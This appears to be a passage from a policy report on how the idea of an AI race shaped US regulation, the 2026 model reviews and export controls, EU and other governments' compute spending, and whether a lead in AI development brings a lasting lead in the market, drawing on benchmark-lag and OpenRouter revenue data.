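The federal government has also used the race as an argument against state regulation of AI. Under the Action Plan, agencies that distribute AI funding should consider each state's "AI regulatory climate" and may give less to states whose rules could make the funding less effective. The plan also says that Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws". A later executive order went further by setting up a Justice Department task force for AI lawsuits, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* by the law firm Taft (2026). Another law firm, Pillsbury (2026), reports that the department joined a lawsuit by the developer xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms. Members of both parties in Congress also circulated a draft that would temporarily override some state laws.

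The race premise seems weakest as an argument against state AI laws. Complying with fifty different sets of rules would cost developers something, but the argument about China holds only if that cost is large enough to change which country leads. Neither the campaign against SB 1047 nor the Action Plan estimated it. Some state laws also have little to do with who trains the best model. A law against discrimination in hiring or lending, for example, mostly affects companies that use AI. The argument has not deterred states much either, as California and New York have passed a series of laws on frontier models.

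The idea of a race fits military buying better, because the value of an army's AI depends on how it compares with its opponent's. The 2021 commission recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. The department's request for AI money more than doubled, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but remained well short of that goal. The Action Plan adds regular comparisons of how far American and rival forces have adopted AI. In written testimony to a House committee, Beall (2025) urged the government to remove bureaucratic barriers so that what had taken years would take days. The Pentagon's requests are small next to commercial spending, as Microsoft's capital expenditure in a single quarter of 2026 was 25 times the 2024 request.

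Building permits matter more for total spending. The official online summary of *America's AI Action Plan* contrasts American energy capacity, which has "stagnated since the 1970s", with China's rapidly growing grid. Aschenbrenner had similarly noted a year earlier that China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the whole United States had. On the day the plan came out, Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centres, one of three orders listed by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The comparison with China is fair, since electricity limits data centres and China builds power stations faster. But a company with customers waiting for computing capacity would want quicker permits even if China had no AI industry.

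The race narrative has probably changed American rules more than it has changed public spending on research. The commission wanted $40 billion for AI research, which it called a "modest down payment". That is about two and a half times the research grants that Stanford HAI counted for the twelve years to 2024. Looser rules and faster permits cost the government little, and they let hyperscalers spend their own money sooner. The narrative has therefore removed some obstacles to these companies' spending, whether they are spending out of fear or confidence.

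### 2026: reviews, a ban and talks

In the spring of 2026 the White House prepared an executive order under which developers could voluntarily give the government early access to their most capable models. The main worry was hacking, because Anthropic's Mythos model had proved very good at finding flaws in software. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May with technology executives present, but he called off the ceremony about three hours before it began, saying that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, had phoned that morning to warn that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system and hand China the lead.

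The draft was mild. It explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing and dealt mostly with protecting the government's own computers. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a review of up to 90 days would be a real drawback in a fast-moving race, but they think the protection justifies it.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, without a ceremony, according to Fortune (2026). BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's comparison of the two texts, finds only two notable differences. The government's maximum period of early access fell from 90 days to 30, though some people in the industry had wanted 14, and the commerce secretary gained a role in the consultations. The official text, in the Federal Register (2026), still includes the phrase "our global AI dominance". The idea of a race delayed the order by twelve days and probably helped to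 cut the review period by two-thirds, but it did not stop the government from setting up a review.

Ten days later the Commerce Department acted much more forcefully, imposing export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and barring foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. This account comes from the Internet Governance Project (2026), a group of academics who generally favour open markets. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

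For those 18 days, the government treated a model as it had treated chips, as something too valuable or too dangerous for foreigners to have. That makes sense if the race is for a military or hacking advantage, but not if it is for the largest ecosystem, because customers abroad will hesitate to depend on a product that Washington can switch off overnight. A month earlier, American Global Strategies (2026) had argued that the United States "must win the race for global adoption", on price and quantity as well as performance. During the same weeks, the Chinese developer Zhipu was winning business customers with a cheap open-weight model.

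Relations with China also changed. Before Trump and Xi met in the spring, Zhang (2026) predicted that the most important bargaining might be over chips, models, supply chains and standards. After another summit, in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China referred to keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in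 the written statements released afterwards.

American leaders can hold these talks and still believe in a race. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump declaring in September that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his government tightened its chip rules in the same month as the Shenzhen meeting. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms limits while they were still rivals, and the 2021 commission recommended a dialogue with China alongside its plan to win. Beall told Congress in 2025 that America should dominate commercially and militarily, but that the superintelligence race could not be won, "only survived", and that a treaty might be needed.

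The goal of the race has changed more than the belief in it. Under Biden the goal was to reach AGI first, and in Trump's first year back it was to sell American technology to the world. In 2026 the administration kept the second goal but also began to fear what the most capable models could do no matter who used them, including Americans. That fear led to the June review and probably to the dialogue, but neither country has yet lost any of its position as a result. A stronger sign that belief in the race was weakening would be a concession by either country that slowed its own developers regardless of what the other did, or a written limit that each could check. Nothing the two governments reported from Shenzhen goes that far.

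## How fear of dependence drives spending by other governments

Most governments took no part in the Shenzhen talks and don't expect to lead the world in AI, but they are spending on it too. They worry less about coming second than about relying on foreign suppliers, who could raise prices, withdraw a service or be ordered by their own governments to cut customers off. They also worry that domestic industry will shrink if the profits from AI go abroad.

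Fear of dependence differs from fear of falling behind rivals, since a country could use AI better than all its rivals and still depend on an American supplier. A country that fears being cut off needs enough computing power to keep its hospitals, banks and armed forces running. Its budget therefore depends mostly on its own needs, whereas a country that wants to win has to build more whenever its rival does. Governments often mix the two aims, most clearly in the European Union.

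### The European Union's gigafactories

On 30 July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, invited bids to build up to seven AI "gigafactories", which are data centres. According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), four of them must have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and the other three at least 100,000 each, or at least 600,000 in all if all seven are built. The EU already has 19 smaller "AI factories" attached to its supercomputers. *Europe's AI Revolution Runs on Public Infrastructure* (Kapoor, 2026) puts European investment in AI factories and supercomputing at about €10 billion for 2021 to 2027.

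The planned total for the gigafactories is €30 billion, which DW (2026) converts to $34 billion. The EU and its member states would provide €10 billion and private investors €20 billion. Most of this money is not yet secured. Open Future reports that the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, which member states should match, and that any further EU money depends on the next long-term budget. Bidding closed on 12 November, and european.cloud (2026) expects decisions early in 2027, so no bidder has received any money yet.

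According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), private consortia will build and run the AI gigafactories, and the EU and several member states will buy computing time on them. The consortia must find their other customers themselves. Cytera (2026) warns in *Europe’s Gigafactory Miracle — or Mirage?* that a subsidised site without enough paying users would waste public money on American chips and software.

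The EU's official reasons for spending on AI are mostly about dependence. EuroHPC JU lists "resilience and strategic autonomy" alongside technological leadership. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) describes a Commission report from June that found the EU's five largest cloud providers were all American. The Commission warned that this dependence could expose European data to foreign governments and interrupt critical services.

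The gigafactories would reduce only part of that dependence. *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure* (Ceccarelli, 2026), a set of slides for a Commission workshop, estimates that almost all the AI chips and systems in European data centres come from a few suppliers outside the EU. The Commission has signed letters of intent with three American chip companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. Europeans would own the buildings and decide who uses them, but they would have to buy the next generation of chips from the same suppliers.

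### A target of 15% of the world's compute

On 30 November 2026 Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, presented a blueprint with ten initiatives. One is to raise Europe's share of the world's compute to 15% by 2030, and others concern semiconductors, preventive healthcare, farming and defence (EUbusiness, *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth*, 2026). NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026) describes the 15% as a target the EU has already set, and as triple its present share. EUbusiness describes it as a recommendation that the Commission will now review. Stanciuc's *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (2026) reports that a coalition including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager had proposed the same figure in September.

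The cost of this target depends on how much compute the rest of the world builds. Suppose Europe has 5 of the world's 100 units of compute today, and the world total doubles every year for four years, to 1,600. Europe would then need 240 units to hold a 15% share, 48 times what it has now. If the world total grew by 50% a year instead, Europe would need only about 76 units. Its hospitals and factories might need the same amount of compute in both cases.

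A target set as a share of the world total commits Europe to a race, even if the goal is security. A target for reducing dependence could instead be enough compute to run essential services for a year without American suppliers.

The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has put the cost of keeping up, including minerals, chips and energy, at around €500 billion (about $570 billion), most of it private money. That is less than Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend in 2026 alone. Some of it may not be new, since Semafor's *Europe at risk of AI-driven irrelevance* describes much of the EU's earlier €200 billion plan as repackaged.

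European leaders have also changed their minds about their goals. The July tender was for sites that could train frontier models without depending on the United States (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*). In September von der Leyen said that Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology to get the most value from it, which *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls a major shift from 2025. In November she warned that relying on foreign AI would leave Europe's progress "at the mercy of others". These statements are consistent only if Europe uses foreign models in normal times and keeps enough capacity of its own for emergencies.

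Snabe told the Commission that the society best at using AI would win, not the region with the most powerful AI. But he also said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). A consortium chosen early in 2027 would have little more than a year to build its gigafactory before the 18 months ended.

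### Britain, Japan, India and the Gulf

The British government adopted its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025. The investor Matt Clifford, who wrote it, wanted Britain to develop AI and not just use what others make, and recommended a twentyfold increase in public computing power for research by 2030. In June 2025 the government set aside about £2 billion for the plan. It had already spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that uses more than 5,000 Nvidia chips. Foreign companies have promised much more than the state, including about £22 billion from Microsoft in September 2025, so in practice Britain mostly hosts foreign companies' AI infrastructure.

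The Bennett School finds that British policy is poorly coordinated. The government pays for computing power and research without getting hospitals or councils to buy what British companies produce. It has also chosen AI as a growth sector while signalling that it will enforce competition law less vigorously against the dominant technology companies.

Japan has concentrated on chips. In November 2024 its government announced more than ¥10 trillion of support for AI and semiconductors by 2030, including subsidies, loans and guarantees. By spring 2025 it had approved about ¥1.7 trillion for Rapidus, a new company trying to make the most advanced chips at a plant in Hokkaido. Officials justify such spending as economic security, which in Japan means both relying less on others and making products that others can't do without. If Rapidus succeeds, it will serve the second aim in a way that a data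 centre full of imported chips would not.

India's main programme is much smaller. In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with about ₹104 billion over five years, and gave self-reliance and wide access to AI among its reasons. The largest part pays for computing power, which start-ups and researchers rent from private companies at subsidised prices. Spending began slowly, and the government cut the 2024–25 budget from ₹5.5 billion to ₹1.7 billion. India also markets its public systems for digital identity and payments, which the Bennett School calls the "India stack", to other countries.

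| Programme | Public money announced | Days of Amazon's planned 2026 capex | What it mainly buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | €10 billion ($11.4 billion) | 19 | Computing time at new data centres |
| UK action plan | £2 billion ($2.7 billion) | 4 | Public supercomputers and help for British AI companies |
| Japan's chip and AI support | ¥10 trillion ($65 billion) | 108 | Chip factories |
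| IndiaAI Mission | ₹104 billion ($1.25 billion) | 2 | Subsidised computing time |

Even with the private money the EU hopes to attract, its gigafactories would cost as much as Amazon plans to spend in 57 days. This slightly overstates Amazon's spending on AI, because its capital expenditure also pays for warehouses, but the governments' money has to last for several years. These sums would be far too small to win a race to build the best model, but they may be enough for a country that only wants a reserve.

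The Gulf states have more ambitious plans, but no single public budget covers them because the money comes from state-owned funds and companies. Saudi Arabia's public investment fund launched an AI company, Humain, in May 2025. That month, the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, according to an embassy statement that Späth cites. If completed, it would have about a tenth of the capacity that all American data centres had at the end of 2025.

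Oil is the dependence that Gulf governments most want to escape. Saudi Arabia's development plan, Vision 2030, explicitly aims to diversify the economy. To diversify through AI, the Gulf states accept a new dependence on Washington, which must approve exports of the chips they need. They also face a military risk. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, cite Iran's drone attacks on data centres as evidence that a country's compute can become a target in war.

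### Models, hosting or use

A government with limited money has to choose how much to put into domestic models, foreign companies' data centres and the use of AI by its own industries.

Building models is the most expensive choice and the least likely to succeed. France's Mistral, the best-known European developer, has not kept pace with OpenAI or DeepSeek. Skilled researchers are also scarce. Späth cites estimates that fewer than 1,000 people in the world can advance frontier models, and American salaries draw many European researchers away. A country can spend less by adapting an open-weight model to its own language and laws. Vietnam, one of the Bennett School's examples, supports research on local-language models and a domestic technology company, FPT, while keeping its foreign partners.

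Hosting costs the state less, because the foreign company pays for the building. CFG's *AI preparedness* recommends special zones where data centres get permits faster. ECFR's *Tomorrow’s market today* makes an economic case for building in Europe. A megawatt-hour of European electricity cost about $95 in 2025, and the newest AI chips could use it to generate about $8,540 of rental revenue at Amazon's list prices. Much of that revenue would have to pay for the chips. But the figures suggest that expensive electricity is a smaller handicap than it seems, because if American electricity cost a third as much, the saving would be less than 1% of the revenue.

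The host country gets little else from a data centre. Kapoor describes one planned in Germany that will use as much electricity as 600,000 households and employ around 120 people. A foreign owner would still have to obey its own government, even with the data centre on German soil.

Spending on applying AI suits countries that are already strong in medicine, machinery or finance. The World Economic Forum's *Why targeting specific industry needs can make Europe an AI powerhouse* argues that Europe should build applications for its key industries instead of trying to match the scale of the largest models. This is probably the best use of money for economic growth, but it makes losing access to foreign models more harmful, since a hospital that relies on one every day has more to lose than a hospital that has never used one.

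Governments can limit the harm from dependence by planning early. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) lists what a public body may have to do to leave a cloud provider: rewrite its applications, move large amounts of data, replace its identity and monitoring systems, and retrain its staff. These steps will be easier for a ministry that insists on portable software from the start. If a ministry owns a data centre but can't run it without one supplier's software, it has gained much less independence than it paid for.

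### The case against the race metaphor

The Bennett School's July 2026 essay argues that the arms-race metaphor is "actively harmful" to middle powers (rich and middle-income countries other than the United States and China) because it makes AI policy look like a choice between two sides. According to the essay, these governments need a detailed picture of which parts of their economies depend on which suppliers. About two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods is in components, and AI relies on similar supply chains. Most of these components have some alternative, but switching takes preparation. The essay recommends preparing with ordinary tools such as public purchasing, competition policy and support for open models.

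Späth reaches a similar conclusion by looking at each layer of the technology. A government can bargain over terms or switch suppliers in layers where several companies compete, such as cloud computing. But it must accept dependence or do without when there is only one supplier, as with the machines that print the most advanced chips. He calls this "managed dependency" and thinks most states waste effort competing at the frontier, where they can't win.

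Späth's case relies on what he calls the "rubber-band" pattern, in which open models catch up with the best closed ones within three to six months. They do so partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. He acknowledges that the pattern could end if developers found a way to prevent distillation. Countries that had planned around open models would keep the ones they had already downloaded, but would fall further behind each year. More capable models may also cost more to run, which would make access to compute more important even for countries that never train a model.

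The EU's 15% target is good evidence for Bennett School's complaint, because it measures European security by what Americans and Chinese build. The race metaphor may also have some benefits, since a finance ministry is more likely to approve money for a race than for a study of supply chains. Neither Bennett School nor Späth shows how much governments would have spent without talk of a race.

### What the American restrictions tested

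Others think managed dependency is too trusting. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a project that imagines Europe's future if it does too little, calls compute one of the world's most important strategic resources. It expects Europe to host only 3–5% of the world's compute on present trends, and argues that a continent with half would be much harder to cut off. According to Science Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, the American government rations Europe's compute in the project's scenario.

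In June 2026, the US government banned foreign use of two Anthropic models for 18 days, with no exception for allies. Von der Leyen responded at a G7 meeting by telling leaders and technology executives that it was "in our mutual interest" for Europeans to have safe use of the best models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*. The ban showed that even friendly countries can lose access suddenly, a risk that critics of the race metaphor had given too little weight.

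But the Americans cut off models, not computing power. A hospital using one of these models would have lost it even if Europe had owned 600,000 chips, because only Anthropic could supply it. The hospital could have carried on if it had been running an open-weight model, even on a rented American server. The June restrictions are therefore a strong argument for keeping a second model ready, but a weak one for building gigafactories. Späth estimates that the second model would have been three to six months behind. That lag would hardly matter for summarising patient records, but it could matter a great deal for finding software flaws before attackers do.

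The November 2026 rules limiting Chinese companies' remote use of advanced Nvidia chips are a better argument for owning hardware. A country that rents chips abroad can suddenly lose access to them, while chips in its own data centres keep working until they wear out or become obsolete. But these rules targeted a rival. The Biden administration's proposal to limit chip sales to most of the world was closer to what Europeans fear, but Trump dropped it.

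Whether owning compute is worth the money depends on how likely a cut-off from foreign AI is and how long it would last. Suppose a country gains 500 a year from foreign AI, and its own data centres would cost 30 a year more than renting. If the data centres prevented the whole loss from a year-long cut-off, they would be worth building if the yearly chance of a cut-off exceeded 6%. If they prevented only half the loss, because the best models still came from abroad, that chance would have to exceed 12%. Keeping an open-weight model ready might also prevent half the loss, but for 5 a year, so it would be worthwhile if the chance exceeded 2%. An 18-day cut-off would cost only about 25, so the data centres would not pay for themselves even if one happened every year.

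A country can also make itself less likely to be cut off by being useful to its supplier. Cytera suggests that Europe should ask whether each investment would "make Europe harder to bypass". The Dutch company ASML already makes Europe harder to bypass, since the leading chipmakers need its machines. This protection is imperfect because a valuable company also attracts pressure. In the Europe 2031 scenario, both superpowers use their leverage over Europe to influence what happens to ASML.

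### Where governments and companies disagree

Britain has the widest gap between government ambition and company plans. Its government wants the country to make AI, but Computer Weekly reported that British chief executives were the least confident of those BCG surveyed and that few of their companies planned large AI investments. If companies stay this cautious, operators of new British computing capacity may have to look for customers abroad.

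EU officials justify their programmes by what America and China are doing, while companies, judging by the European Central Bank's experiment, take little notice of foreign rivals. The Commission may still be right. A manufacturer that chose a more expensive European cloud provider would bear the whole extra cost, while every other European company would share the benefit of having an alternative to the Americans. Companies will therefore spend too little on avoiding dependence even if the danger is real, which is a standard argument for public money.

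Japanese companies and their government are more alike in that both plan to spend heavily, though the government's money goes mostly to making chips, while most of the companies will buy AI to use. In India, very few chief executives felt mainly pressured, and the government's small programme also suggests little alarm, although the government talks of self-reliance.

Gulf chief executives appear to share their governments' optimism, although BCG's figures for them also include Morocco and South Africa. Many of the largest Gulf companies are state-owned, so their chief executives' confidence is not independent evidence that the governments' plans make commercial sense.

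## Whether leading in AI development decides who leads the market

Companies and governments that fear falling behind usually assume that whoever builds the best AI first, or spends the most on it, will lead the market. If they are wrong, a laggard can catch up later and has less reason to hurry. The evidence so far is mixed. Two American developers earn far more from AI models than their Chinese rivals, yet a leading model loses most of its market share within a few months.

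### Pioneers and later leaders

Pioneers in other industries have done worse than many managers think. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories and found that 47% of pioneers failed and that the average pioneer held 10% of its market. Earlier surveys had put the average share at around 30%, but they covered only surviving companies, and many managers called their own company a pioneer. Golder and Tellis instead used old articles and trade records to identify who came first. Companies that led early in a market's growth did much better, though they entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. Pampers, for example, began selling disposable nappies decades after Chux.

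AI fits this pattern loosely. Researchers at Google described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but OpenAI had the first hugely popular chatbot. Anthropic came later still and now earns more than OpenAI. The 1993 study is a good reason to doubt that pioneers always win. However, most of the products it covered were consumer goods, which change far more slowly than AI, so it is a poor guide to who will lead in AI.

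### What could preserve a lead

A lead in AI could last for at least five reasons:

- **Scale:** a developer with more customers can spread the cost of training over more sales.
- **Data from users:** people's questions and corrections help a developer to improve its next model.
- **Switching costs:** customers may have to test and adapt their software before they can move to a rival.
- **Scarce compute:** a developer that has reserved chips and electricity may leave too little for others.
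- **AI that speeds up AI research:** the best model may help its owner to build the next one sooner.

Other forces also reduce a leader's advantage. Rivals copy the leader's methods and train their own models on the answers its models give. Developers of open-weight models give away abilities that the leader was selling. The price of each ability falls quickly, and many customers can switch models by editing one line of code.

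User data may become more important. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training their models directly on users' feedback, which is harder for a developer to collect when other companies run its model. OpenAI is well placed to do this because ChatGPT's app had almost 995 million monthly users in June 2026, about three times as many as ByteDance's Doubao in second place.

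The evidence on how much compute matters is mixed. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a Rhodium Group report by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), found that American companies spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese ones in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. Chinese developers still narrowed the gap in model quality by using more efficient methods, but also by smuggling chips and training on American models' answers. Yet DeepSeek's founder blames his company's remaining gap mainly on a lack of compute.

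AI that speeds up AI research could do more than anything else to make a lead permanent, and Goujon and colleagues report that leading developers have begun to use their models this way. But a follower that has the same staff and compute as the leader, and gets equally good AI tools four months later, would repeat the leader's progress four months behind. If progress accelerates, the gap in ability would widen because developers would make more progress in four months, but the follower would still be four months behind. For the delay to grow, the leader would need another advantage, such as more compute or a powerful model that only it can use.

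### How far behind open-weight models are

The time an open-weight model takes to match the best closed one is a rough measure of how long a technical lead lasts. For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports when a closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

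Other measurements give longer delays. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes separate figures for hacking and visual reasoning in its collection of findings, *Open-weight models*. It tested visual reasoning with photos of half-built furniture. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, some with private questions.

| What the tests measure | Delay of open-weight models |
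|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| General ability, average for early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |
| Visual and spatial reasoning, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | about 7 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

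The difference between results on public and private benchmarks suggests that some open-weight models do better on tests than in ordinary use, since developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. The true delay may therefore be longer than three or four months. These figures also compare only released models, and a developer may have had a stronger one in private for some time.

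The delay has shown no clear trend since 2025. Epoch AI put it at about three months in October 2025, close to Raschka's latest figure. Before that, the gap in scores had narrowed a great deal. On a four-test composite from SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Meta's open-weight Llama 2 scored 39.9. In December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 scored 94.1, almost level with GPT-4o's 95.5.

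A lead of a few months can still be worth a lot of money. Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open-weight models are always catching up. Customers with those tasks will pay for the best model, while customers with routine tasks can use the cheapest.

### Falling prices

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In one example, from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.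 That fall of more than 700-fold was much faster than average. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost usually falls five- to tenfold a year.

If the price of a given AI ability falls 13-fold a year, it drops by 57% in the four months an open-weight model takes to catch up with the leader.

Falling costs help the leader as well as its rivals. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, points out that frontier developers' own models are getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance, and thinks open-weight models threaten them less for that reason. OpenAI, for instance, made both models in the science example. A leader can therefore compete for routine work too, though it will earn much less from each task.

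### How quickly a model loses its customers

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures how long AI models keep their market share. Economic depreciation is the rate at which an asset's earning power declines with age. The paper reconstructs weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. A trained model works the same today as it did on release, so if it loses value, customers must prefer something else.

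For each model, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the number of tokens sold by the list price, then calculated the model's share of all paid revenue. They used shares because the market was growing fast. The typical leading model that was still on sale after a year earned almost as much in dollars as it had soon after launch, but the market's revenue had grown twelvefold.

A "frontier" model here is one that was among the most capable tenth at release, and its decline is measured from its fourth week on sale. The median frontier model lost half its revenue share within 12 weeks, three quarters within 20 weeks and 96% within a year. The speed varied by task. Frontier models lost half their share of programming work in nine weeks and half their share of role-play in about seven months, while their share of translation did not fall.

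To find out who had gained the lost share, Zhang and colleagues assumed that models at least 26 weeks old stayed equally appealing to customers if their prices didn't change. They therefore attributed any share these models lost to better alternatives. Under this assumption, rivals' newer models took 84% of the share a frontier model lost in its first year, and newer models from the same developer took 14%. Price changes had little effect because developers seldom change a model's price after launch. But when the researchers required models to be at least 52 weeks old, rivals' portion fell to 53%. If customers prefer to stay with the same developer when they switch models, its own newer models account for about a third of the loss, although rivals' models still take more.

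The researchers also derived a formula for the decline. Each customer chooses a model by its ability, its price and how well it suits them. If a model has a share *s* of the market, that share shrinks each year at the rate

θ × (1 − *s*) × *g*.

Here *g* is how much rivals improve in a year, and θ is how strongly customers respond to ability. They measured ability in standard deviations across models and estimated θ at 2.74 and *g* at 1.03. With a typical share of 1.6%, the rate is 2.74 × (1 − 0.016) × 1.03, or 2.78. A share that shrinks continuously at this rate falls to e^(−2.78), or 6% of its starting value, after a year. Their separate accounting of who gained the lost share implies that 8% would remain, which is close to the formula's 6%.

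In four months the frontier advances by about a third of a standard deviation. By these estimates, a model that far behind would sell about 39% as many tokens as an otherwise identical leader at the same price. To sell as many, it would have to charge between a quarter and 60% of the leader's price, depending on which of the researchers' estimates of customers' price sensitivity is right. Moonshot's pricing is in this range. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that it charges half as much as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5.

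OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to switch, so models may lose customers at a different speed elsewhere. The data leave out big companies with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly, and people who use chatbot apps. An old model probably loses app users at least as fast, because developers usually move everyone to a new model when they release it, but those users stay with the developer.

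### Developers last longer than their models

Anthropic had the highest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks, although the lead changed hands eleven times. Anthropic stayed ahead by replacing its own models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of paid revenue in early 2025, then lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release.

A developer can keep its position because its data, methods and infrastructure carry over from one model to the next. Zhang and colleagues found that when a new model put a developer well ahead of the other leading companies, the developer's lead in ability shrank from 0.51 to 0.20 standard deviations over the following year. The estimate is imprecise, but this decline is far slower than the fall in a single model's revenue share.

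The order of the leading companies has also changed outside OpenRouter. *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Menlo Ventures, 2025) estimates each developer's share of company spending on access to language models. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's share fell from 50% to 27%, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so its figures need some caution. By its estimates, the three companies' combined share rose from 69% to 88%, so the market became more concentrated even as its leader changed. Among consumers, OpenAI has kept its early lead.

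OpenAI lost first place in revenue despite spending the most. In 2025 it spent $8.3 billion on compute for research, twice as much as Anthropic, which has since overtaken it. Spending may also be as much a result of success as a cause of it. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic could hardly have afforded this without its new customers and the investors they attracted.

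The market for AI models has therefore not been winner-take-all so far. A few companies share most of the revenue, and their order can change within a couple of years. But by the formula above, a developer with 27% of the market would lose about 87% of its share in a year if it stopped releasing models.

### A game in which the lead alternates

Zhang and colleagues also modelled the race as a *release game* between two identical developers. The most advanced model either could build improves at a steady rate. Every month, each developer either pays a fixed cost to release a model at that level or keeps selling its old one.

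Neither developer in the game wants to stay exactly level with its rival. Suppose three equal developers each have 27% of the market and cheaper alternatives have the rest. If one developer moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead, its share rises to 46%, and if it falls the same distance behind, its share drops to 14%. A developer that spent half its time ahead and half behind would average 30%, more than the 27% it would get by staying level. The two developers in the game therefore take turns in front and never release in the same month.

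| Cost of a release, as a share of the market's annual revenue | Releases per developer each year | Changes of lead each year | Releases per developer if they colluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| 0.6% | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 1–3% | no stable pattern | – | 1.5–2 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

The last column shows how rivalry affects the frequency of releases. When releases are cheap, competing developers release a third to a half more often than they would if they maximised their joint profit, but rivalry makes little difference when releases are expensive.

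The game explains why developers might take turns leading, but it is poor evidence that no developer can stay ahead, because its assumptions make a lasting lead impossible. In the game, a release always brings a developer level with the best possible model, however far behind it was, and being ahead brings no extra user data or faster research. Anthropic's long lead on OpenRouter looks quite different from two equal companies swapping places.

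The paper also disputes the idea that AI rivalry is just a wasteful contest for a fixed prize, because customers gain more from a better model than they pay for it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the profit a developer takes from its rivals is only 74% as large as this net gain to customers, so they conclude that developers invest too little. This calculation holds rivals' investment fixed, but the release game gives a similar answer. Neither calculation counts harm from accidents or misuse, which could reverse the conclusion.

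### Who uses Chinese models

Chinese developers have won many users abroad without earning much from them. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads in 2025 and American models for 31%, according to Goujon and colleagues. Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 1.4 billion downloads, compared with 544 million for Meta's models. Downloads are a weak measure of use, because one company may download a model many times and another may serve millions of people from a single copy.

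American companies that use Chinese models do so mostly to save money. They keep expensive American models for difficult work and send routine requests to cheaper ones, which can cut the cost of running AI by up to 90%. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending while its engineers used far more AI. One of its five methods was to send engineers' requests by default to Chinese models, including Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

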